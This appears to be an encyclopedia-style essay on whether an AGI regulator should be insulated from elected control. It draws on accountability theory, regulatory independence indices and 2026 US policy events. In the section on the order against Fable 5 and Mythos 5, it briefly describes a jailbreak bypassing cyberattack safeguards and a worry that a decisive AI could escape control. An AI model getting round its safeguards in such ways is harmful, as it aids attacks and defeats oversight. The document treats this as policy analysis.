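# Democratic Objections to an Independent AGI Authority

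## The proposed authority and the case for insulating it

An independent AGI authority is a proposed public body with binding power over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), run by people whom elected politicians could not readily dismiss or direct. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The broader term "AGI authority" covers any public or publicly empowered body with binding power over the development or use of the most capable AI, independent or not. The United States has no body created for that purpose, though members of Congress have proposed several since 2023. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law against one company to much the same effect.

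Much of the dispute concerns insulation, the legal arrangements that stop elected officials from dismissing, directing or defunding a body at will. Elected control is the ability of voters, through a president, a government or a legislature, to change what a body does or who runs it. More insulation generally means less elected control, although the trade-off is rarely exact. For example, a legislature that cannot dismiss a board member can still rewrite the law that governs the board.

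### Two hypothetical boards

Real proposals differ in many details, so this section uses two invented ones, a licensing board and a custodian board. The licensing board has seven members who serve ten-year terms. The president can remove them only for cause, meaning for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, and not over policy. The board can refuse or halt the training or release of a frontier model, a model at the leading edge of capability. The custodian board also has seven members, with the same terms and protection from removal, but it holds and runs the most capable AI system itself.

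A licensing board can only block models that companies want to release. If it is too strict, useful models arrive late or never, and if it is too lax, a dangerous one gets out. In both cases the companies still own the models, and the board has no system of its own to use. Congress can undo a bad refusal by passing a law. A custodian board has its own system and decides what it works on, who may use it and for what purposes. These decisions soon become choices about research, policing and defence that elected governments normally make. A legislature that wanted those choices back would also be in dispute with a board whose system was the best strategic adviser in the country. An argument for the licensing board may therefore fall well short of justifying the custodian board.

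### The case for insulation

One argument for insulating the authority is that it would keep safety rules stable across administrations. A rule is less useful if developers expect the next administration to drop it, and some of the work these rules govern takes longer than the time between elections. If the seven members' terms are evenly staggered, a president would fill about three seats in four years and need a second term to appoint a majority.

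US policy on AI changed within months in 2026, without an election. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The order set up a voluntary framework in which the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued an order that took two of the most capable models off the market. In September, as Pantazi (2026) reported in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*, Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", and by the end of the month he had signed an accord with the companies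 on audits and internal controls.

A board with fixed terms and published standards would probably have moved less. That is a gain only if the standards were sound, and the first appointments matter a great deal. Unless the founding statute says otherwise, the president in office when the board opens nominates all seven members, and for-cause removal then protects them from the next president, whether they are careful or reckless.

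Favouritism is the second worry. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, thinks frontier AI may settle into a handful of "national champion" companies with an outsized share of market value, prestige and government contracts. Officials who both regulate and depend on such firms have strong reasons to trade favours with them. He calls the result a "Medici vicious circle", the economist Luigi Zingales's phrase, in which companies use market power to gain political power and political power to gain more market power. The executive branch now treats one company more harshly than others, and could later favour that company or its rival. On this view, people who want strict enforcement have as much reason to want regulators insulated from politics as people who find the present regime excessive. However, Wilf-Townsend does not conclude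 that Congress should create an insulated board. He thinks the Supreme Court has ruled that out, regards absolute independence as neither attainable nor desirable, and prefers private auditors working under a federal overseer.

The most basic argument for insulating the authority is that no single leader can be trusted with decisive AI. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). A reader of any party can test this idea by imagining the politician they trust least in that office. Presidents ordinarily act through many officers, analysts and civil servants, any of whom can object, resign or go to the press. An AI system that does their work removes some of those chances to refuse. If that system is also far more capable than any other, the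 person directing it might gain an advantage that the next election could not undo.

This makes it a democratic argument for limiting elected control, since elected control is worth little unless the next election counts. The argument holds only if one system is far enough ahead to be decisive and seven board members would be safer holders of power than one president. The second condition is the central question for the custodian board, but it is easy to grant for the licensing board, which never holds the system.

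### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The events of June 2026 are the nearest thing to a test of direct political control. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent two months on a limited release and on briefing the government before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Three days after the launch, on a Friday evening, it received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the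 Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

The government cited national security. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specifics, and the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing the safeguards meant to keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. That is a serious reason, even by the company's own account. Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a method that bypasses all the safeguards. In April, as Gadinis recounts, it had judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release. An official who believes there is a flaw in the safeguards on such a system has grounds to act that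 evening and hold a hearing later.

Anthropic disputed the facts. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry. A large group of cybersecurity experts also objected within days. Wilf-Townsend grants that the government had clear reasons for concern, but faults the order for being unilateral and opaque, for having no published standard behind it, and for apparently targeting one company when its direct competitors may have been in a similar position. It was easy to suspect the government's motives, because in February the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, a step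 that a federal court blocked. At the end of July the government had still not disclosed its evidence, so outsiders could not check it against the rebuttal from Anthropic, which had its own interests at stake.

The episode is strong evidence for a lawful procedure but weaker evidence for an insulated licensing board. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could impose all of those requirements on a Commerce Department official whom the president can fire at will. Only the complaint about singling out one company is a reason for insulation in particular, and that complaint is the hardest to prove while the evidence stays secret. Creating a board would not by itself have prevented the directive, because the Commerce Department would have kept its export-control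 powers unless the same statute took them away. Wilf-Townsend himself thinks it unwise to move national security reviews out of the executive branch.

It also shows that the United States already had something close to licensing. According to Gadinis, Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July only after the federal government approved.

### Proposals and executive actions up to December 2026

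Support for an independent licensing body peaked in 2023. That year, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an "independent oversight body" would license advanced AI, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress. Of the main American proposals, the framework comes closest to the licensing board. It is now mostly obsolete because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president may dismiss a federal trade commissioner over policy despite a statute limiting such removals.

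Later proposals in Congress put the power elsewhere. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place, and to permanently ban what he calls superintelligence, AI more capable than humans and able to operate beyond their control. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, wants an office that could block a model's release. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, groups both with a Treasury plan for an industry-run regulator under a Treasury official, and observes that all three leave final authority with a federal official whom the president can fire. Sanders's agency and Thune's office could have a great deal of power over companies without any insulation from the president.

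The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes its structure. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that regulators could adjust by rule. Large developers would have to report safety incidents and publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, deployment decisions and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The very largest would also have to hire independent verification organisations, private auditors that assess a developer's governance and safeguards. An under secretary of commerce would write the rules, evaluate incident reports and license the auditors.

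The auditors would partly insulate the daily inspection of companies from the White House, but they would get their licences from an official whom the president can remove at will. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925* (2026), the bill would exempt assessment reports given to the under secretary from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, so the public would see only part of the auditors' work. LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As of September, it showed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

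The executive branch has chosen to cooperate with AI companies. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that Trump signed an executive order and an accord with the companies on 29 September 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with them instead of regulating them. The order mainly changes vocabulary, requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition stays the same for now, but the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

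The accord has more substance but no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists leaders of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among the signatories. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. Some were already doing part of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

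Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members lost their protection in *Slaughter*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). Its charter, quoted in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026), requires it to plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture".

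At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted that charter, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but only an agency with its own legal powers could penalize them.

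None of the current American proposals or bodies is insulated. The Force is about as uninsulated as a public body can be, since its leaders work for the president and have no fixed terms on it. This form of elected control has not obviously followed public opinion. Trump dismissed the fear that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, but a Politico-Public First poll in September, which Pantazi cites, found that 63% of American adults see at least a moderate risk of it. A supporter of insulation can take that gap as a reason to give the decision to steadier decision-makers. A critic can answer that voters can close the gap at an election, and that an insulated board would remove that remedy.

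Critics of an independent authority raise three objections. Voters who dislike the board's decisions cannot replace its members or change its course, even through the people they elect. The AI companies, which have the money and most of the expertise, may capture the board and turn its rules to their own advantage. And a board strong enough to restrain both those companies and a president may become a power that nobody can restrain.

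## Two kinds of accountability: explaining decisions and being controlled

Accountability can mean answerability, the duty to explain and justify decisions to someone entitled to question them, or controllability, the power of someone outside the body to direct it, reverse its decisions or replace its members. A board can have a lot of one and very little of the other. Critics who object that voters cannot replace the board's members often call it unaccountable. Its defenders can reply that the members would publish their reasons, testify before Congress and defend their decisions in court. Both may be right, because the critics are talking about controllability and the defenders about answerability.

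### What counts as accountability

Many scholars of public administration use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can be a person or an institution. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

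This definition excludes some practices that often pass for accountability. Publishing data does not qualify because no particular forum has to examine it, and consultation does not qualify because it comes before a decision rather than after it. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies. In many countries they cannot punish anyone, but they can be very effective at getting redress.

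Control is broader than answerability, the duty to explain and justify decisions. It includes orders, budgets and laws that steer officials in advance, without requiring anyone to justify what they do. A president who phones an agency head and dictates a licensing decision controls the agency, but nobody has had to explain the decision. Answerability alone falls slightly short of Bovens's definition of accountability, which also requires that officials can face consequences.

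Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, divides accountability into five dimensions. An organisation is transparent if it reveals the facts of its performance and liable if it faces consequences for that performance. It is controllable if it does what its principal, the person or body it works for, wants. It is responsible if it follows the rules, and responsive if it meets the needs of the people it serves. Koppell argues that people who demand "accountability" often want different dimensions of it, and that an organisation trying to satisfy them all can become ineffective, a condition he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". His case study is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which administers the internet's address directory and drew heavy criticism in its first four years while its leaders faced conflicting expectations.

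A licensing board could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a company applies to release a model that helps chemists but has a flaw in its safeguards. The president wants it released, most voters want it stopped, and the board may by law weigh only the test results. Publishing those results would show attackers where the flaw is. No decision satisfies everyone, and even a compromise, such as delaying the release and blacking out half the evidence, might leave all sides unhappy.

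The evidence that conflicting expectations disable organisations is mixed. *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the heads of government agencies in Australia and six European countries. Almost all answered to several important forums, but only about half thought those forums expected conflicting things. Where expectations conflicted, ministries tended to tighten control, and agencies cultivated outside supporters. Both sides also met more people and gathered more information before deciding, which looks more like extra work than paralysis. The survey recorded agency heads' perceptions, so it cannot show whether their decisions got worse.

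### Punishing officials or choosing good ones

*Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 1999) defines one person as accountable to another if she is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward her for how she does it. This definition doesn't require her to explain her decisions. Fearon then distinguishes two uses of elections. Voters can punish poor performance, so that incumbents behave well for fear of losing office. Voters can also try to select good politicians, who would do what voters want without that threat.

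Using elections to punish poor performance can conflict with using them to select good officials. A voter who cares only about the future picks whichever candidate now looks better, even if that means keeping an incumbent who deserves punishment, and this weakens the threat of punishment. The conflict goes away if a "good type" simply means someone who works hard unwatched, because poor performance is then evidence that the incumbent is not a good type.

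A ten-year appointment relies mostly on selecting the right person. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2008) argues that this is reasonable only if the official already wants what the people choosing her want and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. Those people then need to monitor her relatively little. Mansbridge adds that selection is most efficient when officials face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. Officials who license frontier AI fit that description well.

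Her conditions about motives are much harder to meet. A candidate for a central bank may have a long record of speeches and votes, but hardly anyone has a record of deciding whether to halt a frontier model. Nominees also have a strong incentive to tell senators what they want to hear.

How much a board of seven protects against bad appointments depends on how well the president judges nominees and whether the mistakes are independent. If a president judges each nominee correctly nine times in ten, and the mistakes are independent, a majority of the board will be sound more than 99% of the time. If the president is right only six times in ten, the figure falls to about 71%. But a president who chose all seven members by the same mistaken test would make the same mistake seven times, and the board's size would then protect little against it.

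Even a board that perfectly matches the people who selected it may not match what the country wants two elections later. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters deciding whether to replace incumbents they observe. Some politicians always make an effort, and others shirk when it suits them. Where incentives are weak, the shirkers never fully reform, and selection matters more than discipline. This result supports relying on selection, but voters in the model can keep replacing incumbents who disappoint them. With ten-year terms and for-cause removal, a particular board member could normally be replaced only once a decade.

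### Three hard cases

The chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, testifies to Congress twice a year. Legislators can question the chair harshly, but no committee can order a cut in interest rates. The chair has to explain the Fed's decisions, but Congress has very little control over them. This works partly because anyone can compare the testimony with published figures for inflation and unemployment. A licensing board would have no comparable figure for the disasters it prevented.

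A federal judge gives written reasons for her rulings and keeps her office unless Congress impeaches and removes her. A higher court can still reverse her rulings, so her decisions are controllable even though she is not. Congress or a court could overturn a licensing board's refusal to grant a license in much the same way, while all seven members kept their seats.

Suppose the president can dismiss an official at any moment, but the official explains nothing in public because the work is secret. This official is accountable to the president on Fearon's definition, but not accountable to the public at all on Bovens's. The export-control order against Anthropic in June came close to this, since officials answerable to the president issued it on evidence that the government kept secret. Voters could punish the president for the order at the next election, but they had no good way to tell whether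 it deserved punishment. Bovens argues that to judge a government, voters need the information that accountability produces. Elected control of secret work is therefore weaker than it looks, because it depends on the few people who see the files.

### Whom the licensing board would answer to

Bovens lists five kinds of forum for public bodies: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. For the licensing board, the main possible forums are the president, Congress, the courts, auditors, the AI companies and the public. The table is based on the assumption that the courts would enforce a rule that board members can be removed only for cause, which is doubtful after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

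| Forum | What it can learn | What it can demand | What it can do if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | The board's reports and anything else the statute makes it share | Consultation, if the statute provides for it, but no particular decision | Criticise the board, dismiss members for cause, nominate successors |
| Congress | Testimony and documents, including secret ones in closed session | Answers, by subpoena if necessary | Rewrite the statute, reverse a decision by law, cut funding, impeach members |
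| Courts | The record behind a disputed decision | A legal justification | Set the decision aside |
| Auditors | Internal files, spending and procedures | Access to records and a response to findings | Publish criticism and report to Congress |
| Companies | The board's reasons for decisions on their own models | A hearing and a written explanation | Sue or lobby |
| Public | Published decisions and press reports | Records that the law does not exempt | Vote for a different president or Congress |

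A statute could give the president more information without giving him control. Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) tentatively proposes a five-member commission. It might have to consult the secretaries of defence and state and the White House budget director in certain cases, and report on AI risks within 90 days of its creation. Such duties would let the administration object before a decision, but the commission could still go ahead.

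Congress has the strongest formal powers, though they are slow. Reversing one refusal takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Congress can cut the budget more quickly, unless the statute gives the board its own income, but a cut punishes the whole body for one decision.

It is also unclear how well legislators would judge what they heard. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls Congress unprepared on AI and wants a bipartisan commission of public and private members to work out solutions, citing precedents from after the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Legislators who cannot follow a technical answer can still ask the question, but they will struggle to tell whether a confident explanation is a good one.

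Theory offers some support for working through the legislature anyway. Vlaicu (2009) compared executives elected directly by voters with executives appointed by an elected legislature. In his model, control through the legislature can improve performance more than direct election, especially on complex issues, when voters are well-informed monitors and the legislature is independent of the executive. The comparison is only suggestive for the United States, where the president would nominate the board and the Senate would only confirm it. Congress is also less independent of the president when one party controls both.

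Courts have less discretion than Congress but can act on a single case. But someone has to sue first, and a company whose model the authority rejected is much more likely to do so than members of the public who think an approval was reckless.

Auditors, such as an inspector general, could examine files kept secret from the public, but they usually cannot enforce their recommendations. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability, because auditors have no direct authority over the body they inspect and get their influence from reporting to a minister or legislature that has it. A good audit of the licensing board would therefore achieve little if Congress ignored it.

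The companies would know more about their own models than anyone else and would study every decision closely. That makes them useful critics, but they have no mandate to judge the board on everyone else's behalf. Some designs would give them a larger role. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) said that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US securities brokers. FINRA's members are the brokerage firms it regulates. In an AI version, the companies might help run the body that judges them as well as receive its explanations.

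Although the public has the best claim to an explanation, it has the fewest means of getting one. Bovens doubts that citizens' panels and interest groups always amount to a full accountability forum, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. Voters can act only through the president and Congress, and board members' staggered terms would slow even a president elected on a promise to change the board.

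### Does explaining restrain anyone?

Critics of insulation can argue that explaining decisions without facing possible sanctions is only publicity. Bovens partly agrees, since he thinks being held to account differs from merely providing information in that it carries the possibility of some kind of sanction. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2004) likewise includes the right to impose sanctions in its definition of accountability. On this view, if the seven members publish a careful opinion, sit through an angry hearing and then do as they planned, they have not been held to account unless someone can sanction them.

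ICANN gives the argument some support. According to *ICANN Inc*, private corporations normally answer to members or shareholders, to competitors, or to an outside regulator or court, and none of these applied to ICANN. It responded to complaints by adding opportunities for comment, review and participation. These evidently did not resolve the complaints, because BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* recounts that a 2016 settlement then gave a body called the Empowered Community authority to appoint and remove ICANN's directors. The parallel is imperfect, because the licensing board would be subject to courts and a legislature from the start.

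BTW Media's *Accountability Metrics That Count Meetings Instead of Corrections* proposes judging an organisation by how many decisions it corrects after a challenge and how long each correction takes, with less weight on the number of meetings and documents. A licensing board that held many hearings but never changed a decision would score badly.

Defenders of insulation reply that officials care about their reputations and adjust their conduct before anyone complains. The ombudsmen in Bovens's account are one example. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain, who put their reports on individual schools online, are another. Bovens saw little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, either by complaining or by changing schools, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Losing a reputation can also be the penalty, as it was for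 Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, who lost her public standing and her career through the publicity.

These cases show that the forum asking the questions need not be the one that can punish. They are weaker evidence that explanation works when no one can punish, because ombudsmen can usually turn to a parliament, parents could at least in principle move their children, and Cresson also had to appear in court. For the licensing board, the body able to punish would be Congress. Board members would have good reason to fear it if they angered most of the country, but much less reason to fear it over a single licence.

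Sunstein would rely on reputation to restrain the president as well. He thinks Congress probably cannot make his commission independent, and suggests that the president might publicly promise to remove its members only for cause. He thinks this promise could matter even though nobody could enforce it. It would matter most to a president who did not want to be seen breaking it.

Concern for reputation can also distort decisions. Hall (2015), reviewing research on accountability in organisations, notes that earlier studies linked it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Concern for reputation would probably make a licensing board too cautious. If the board approves a dangerous model, news reports of the harm may name its members. If it refuses a safe one, the public never sees what the model would have done, and the complaints come mainly from the company that wanted to sell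 it.

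## Independence in law and independence in practice

Ten-year terms and for-cause removal would give the licensing board formal independence, meaning the freedom from politicians that the law grants it. Actual independence is how freely the board decides in practice. A president might leave a weakly protected board alone, or get a strongly protected one to comply by phoning its members. Most arguments about political insulation concern formal independence, because anyone can check it by reading the statute. Whether voters have lost control depends on actual independence, which is much harder to observe.

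### Scoring a statute

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, adapted an index of formal independence from earlier work on central banks. It consists of 21 questions about an agency's legal position, in five groups: the agency head, the board members, relations with government and parliament, finance and organisation, and regulatory powers. Each answer scores from 0 to 1, with 1 the most independent. A term of more than eight years scores 1, for example, and a four-year term 0.4. If politicians can dismiss a member only for reasons unrelated to policy, the score is 0.67, and if they can do so at will, it is 0. Gilardi averages the answers within each group and then averages the five groups:

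independence = (head + members + relations + finance + powers) / 5

He applied the index to 33 regulators in seven western European countries. Market and utility regulators generally scored higher than food and medicines regulators. He attributed this to governments' need to convince private investors that the rules would last. Medicines agencies decide whether a product may go on sale, much as the licensing board would. Their scores varied widely, with Germany's at 0.21 and Britain's at 0.70.

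Suppose, using invented figures, that the licensing board scores 0.8 for its head, 0.8 for its members, 0.5 for its relations with government and parliament, 0.3 for finance and organisation, and 0.6 for its powers, an average of 0.60. If removal protection disappears, as it may already have done under *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the first two scores fall to 0.4, the average drops to 0.44.

Applied strictly, Gilardi's scoring would give a much smaller fall. Dismissal is one of six questions in each of the first two groups, so cutting it from 0.67 to 0 lowers the total by only about 0.045, to roughly 0.56. To reach 0.44, a scorer would also have to treat the ten-year terms as lasting only as long as the president likes, and ignore any legal requirement that members be independent. That may be the more realistic reading, but it requires a political judgement that goes beyond the text of the statute.

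### What averaging hides

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If the same invented board has removal protection but scores only 0.1 for finance, because the White House controls its money and staff, it averages 0.56. A board that raises its own income and scores 0.9 for finance, but whose members the president can fire at will, also averages 0.56. A president would pressure these two boards in different ways.

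The equal weights also produce odd results because the regulatory powers group has only one question, which is whether the agency shares its powers with anyone else. That question therefore counts for a fifth of the total, six times as much as the question about dismissing board members. Gilardi acknowledged that any way of combining the groups is arbitrary and chose equal weights as the simplest. His index also gives an agency the top mark for having no duties to parliament, so it treats some accountability to parliament as a loss of independence.

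Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, let the data set the weights. They surveyed regulators worldwide, received answers about 175 of them, and treated formal independence as a latent variable, something nobody can observe directly but which shows in a pattern of answers. Examiners use the same kind of model to infer a student's ability and to find out which questions separate strong students from weak ones. Here the agencies are the students and the legal provisions are the questions:

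x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

In this equation, θᵢ is the formal independence of agency i, and αⱼ reflects how readily agencies in general score well on provision j. The weight βⱼ measures how sharply that provision separates more independent agencies from less independent ones, and εᵢⱼ is random error. Each time x* rises past a threshold, the agency moves into a higher answer category, such as from a five-year term to a six-year one. The model estimates the gaps between thresholds, whereas Gilardi spaced his scores evenly.

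Hanretty and Koop dropped four of the questions after finding that they did not measure formal independence. Two asked who appoints the head and the board members, and one asked whether the agency has sole powers in its field. The fourth concerned duties to the legislature. Agencies with heavier duties to report tended to be more independent on the other questions, contrary to the usual assumption. This is some evidence that a legislature can demand explanations from a body without controlling it. The most informative question was the length of board members' terms.

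Under this model, the licensing board and the custodian board would get the same independence score if their statutes differed only in their powers. That seems right, because a custodian board is more alarming for what it can do with its independence, and an index that combined independence with powers would make that objection less clear.

The model's weights reflect which provisions tend to appear together in statutes. This is a weakness because the provision a president would use may be rare or fit the general pattern badly.

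Because an agency can be independent in one way but not another, Selin (2015) gave each of 321 US federal agencies two scores. Using 50 structural features, she estimated one score for the limits on appointing an agency's key decision makers and another for the limits on political review of its policies. She also criticised scholars for fixating on features such as for-cause protection. A board could have seven well-protected members and still have to send every draft rule to the White House, which two scores would show but a single average might not.

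### How regulators behave

Researchers who study independence in practice often count how many agency heads leave. The economist Alex Cukierman and his colleagues devised a turnover rate for central bank governors, which is one divided by their average tenure in years. Three governors in twelve years give an average tenure of four years and a rate of 0.25. A licensing board whose chairs all served full ten-year terms would have a rate of 0.1. Another measure, political vulnerability, is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of agency head.

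Both measures are easy to calculate but also to misread. A chair who does whatever the president wants may keep the job for a decade, and a chair who resigns for family reasons counts the same as one who is forced out.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used these proxies for regulators in seven sectors and 17 western European countries and found that formal independence was an important predictor of actual independence. The rule of law and the number of veto players (political actors whose agreement a decision needs) also mattered. However, a long legal term can lengthen tenures even where the head of the agency takes orders, so any test of this kind has to separate the law's direct effect on tenure from its effect on independence.

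Martino Maggetti looked more closely at fewer agencies. He scored 16 European regulators on matters such as how often they were in contact with politicians, how partisan their appointments were, how much politicians influenced their budgets, and how often staff moved between the agency and politics. He scored their distance from the regulated industry in a similar way. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, give the line that best fits his scores for independence from politicians:

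actual independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

On this line, the invented fall from 0.60 to 0.44 in formal independence would lower actual independence by only about 0.06. Formal scores explained about 5% of the variation in actual scores, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

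That conclusion holds for individual agencies, since a few clear exceptions are enough to establish it. The evidence that legal rules barely matter on average is much weaker. The slope of 0.37 has a standard error of 0.43, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a one-for-one relationship. All 16 bodies were formally independent agencies, so the data exclude the comparison with ordinary ministries, where the law might make the most difference. The correlation is also slightly stronger with a better index of the statutes. Hanretty and Koop found that their index had a correlation of 0.34 with Maggetti's scores, compared with 0.23 for the older one, though neither was statistically significant with so few cases.

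In Maggetti's study, older agencies and those in countries with several veto players tended to be more independent of politicians. A new AGI authority would have no history, although the United States has many veto players. Agencies that were active in European networks of regulators tended to be more independent of industry, perhaps because they had outside expertise and allies.

An agency's distance from politicians is also related to its distance from industry. Maggetti argued that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that politicians control closely should be fairly independent of industry. An agency could still be independent of both, so the argument does not show that a board outside the president's control will be captured by the companies, as critics might claim. The regulators in the study were neither systematically under political control nor systematically captured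 by the industry.

Independence in practice does not guarantee good regulation either. Gilardi and Maggetti describe Britain's Financial Services Authority as independent both in law and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and considerable powers. It still failed to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008 and drew public blame for its light-touch regulation, and the government planned to break it up.

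Other democratic qualities of regulators show a similar gap between law and practice. *Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies* (Policy & Politics, 2025) scored 49 bodies in nine countries on transparency, accountability, participation and inclusiveness. The formal and practical scores often differed significantly, and the four qualities were only weakly correlated with one another. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) attributes much of the gap to daily habits, including how a regulator recruits, keeps and motivates its staff.

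### The American centre for AI testing

The US government already has a small body that tests frontier models. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It cannot license anything, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out its responsibilities.

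In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, though the story gives no example of an altered finding. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and a larger budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

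| Measure | What it would register | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gilardi's and Hanretty and Koop's indices | Very little formal independence, before and after | The new reporting line, since no law changed |
| Selin's two scores | Probably few limits on either appointments or policy review | An informal request to staff |
| Turnover rate | Rapid departures in 2026 | Why they left, and who directs the staff who stayed |
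| Political vulnerability | Nothing, because the government did not change | Pressure from a president already in office |
| Maggetti's scores | Frequent contact with politicians, if researchers learned of it | Whether the contact changed any test result |

The departures are hard to count because sources describe the first one differently. The Associated Press says that the centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, while Mitchell's headline describes a change of plan about appointing a former Anthropic researcher. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The turnover rate is about 4 directors a year if only Fall is counted, and about 7 if a predecessor who lasted a week is included. Either figure suggests an unstable office, but neither shows whether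 the White House was shielding the centre from a company's influence or bringing it under White House influence.

The public had also lost its main way of checking the centre's work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report in June that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The pause makes any political influence on the results much harder to detect, but it would not show up in any of the measures of independence.

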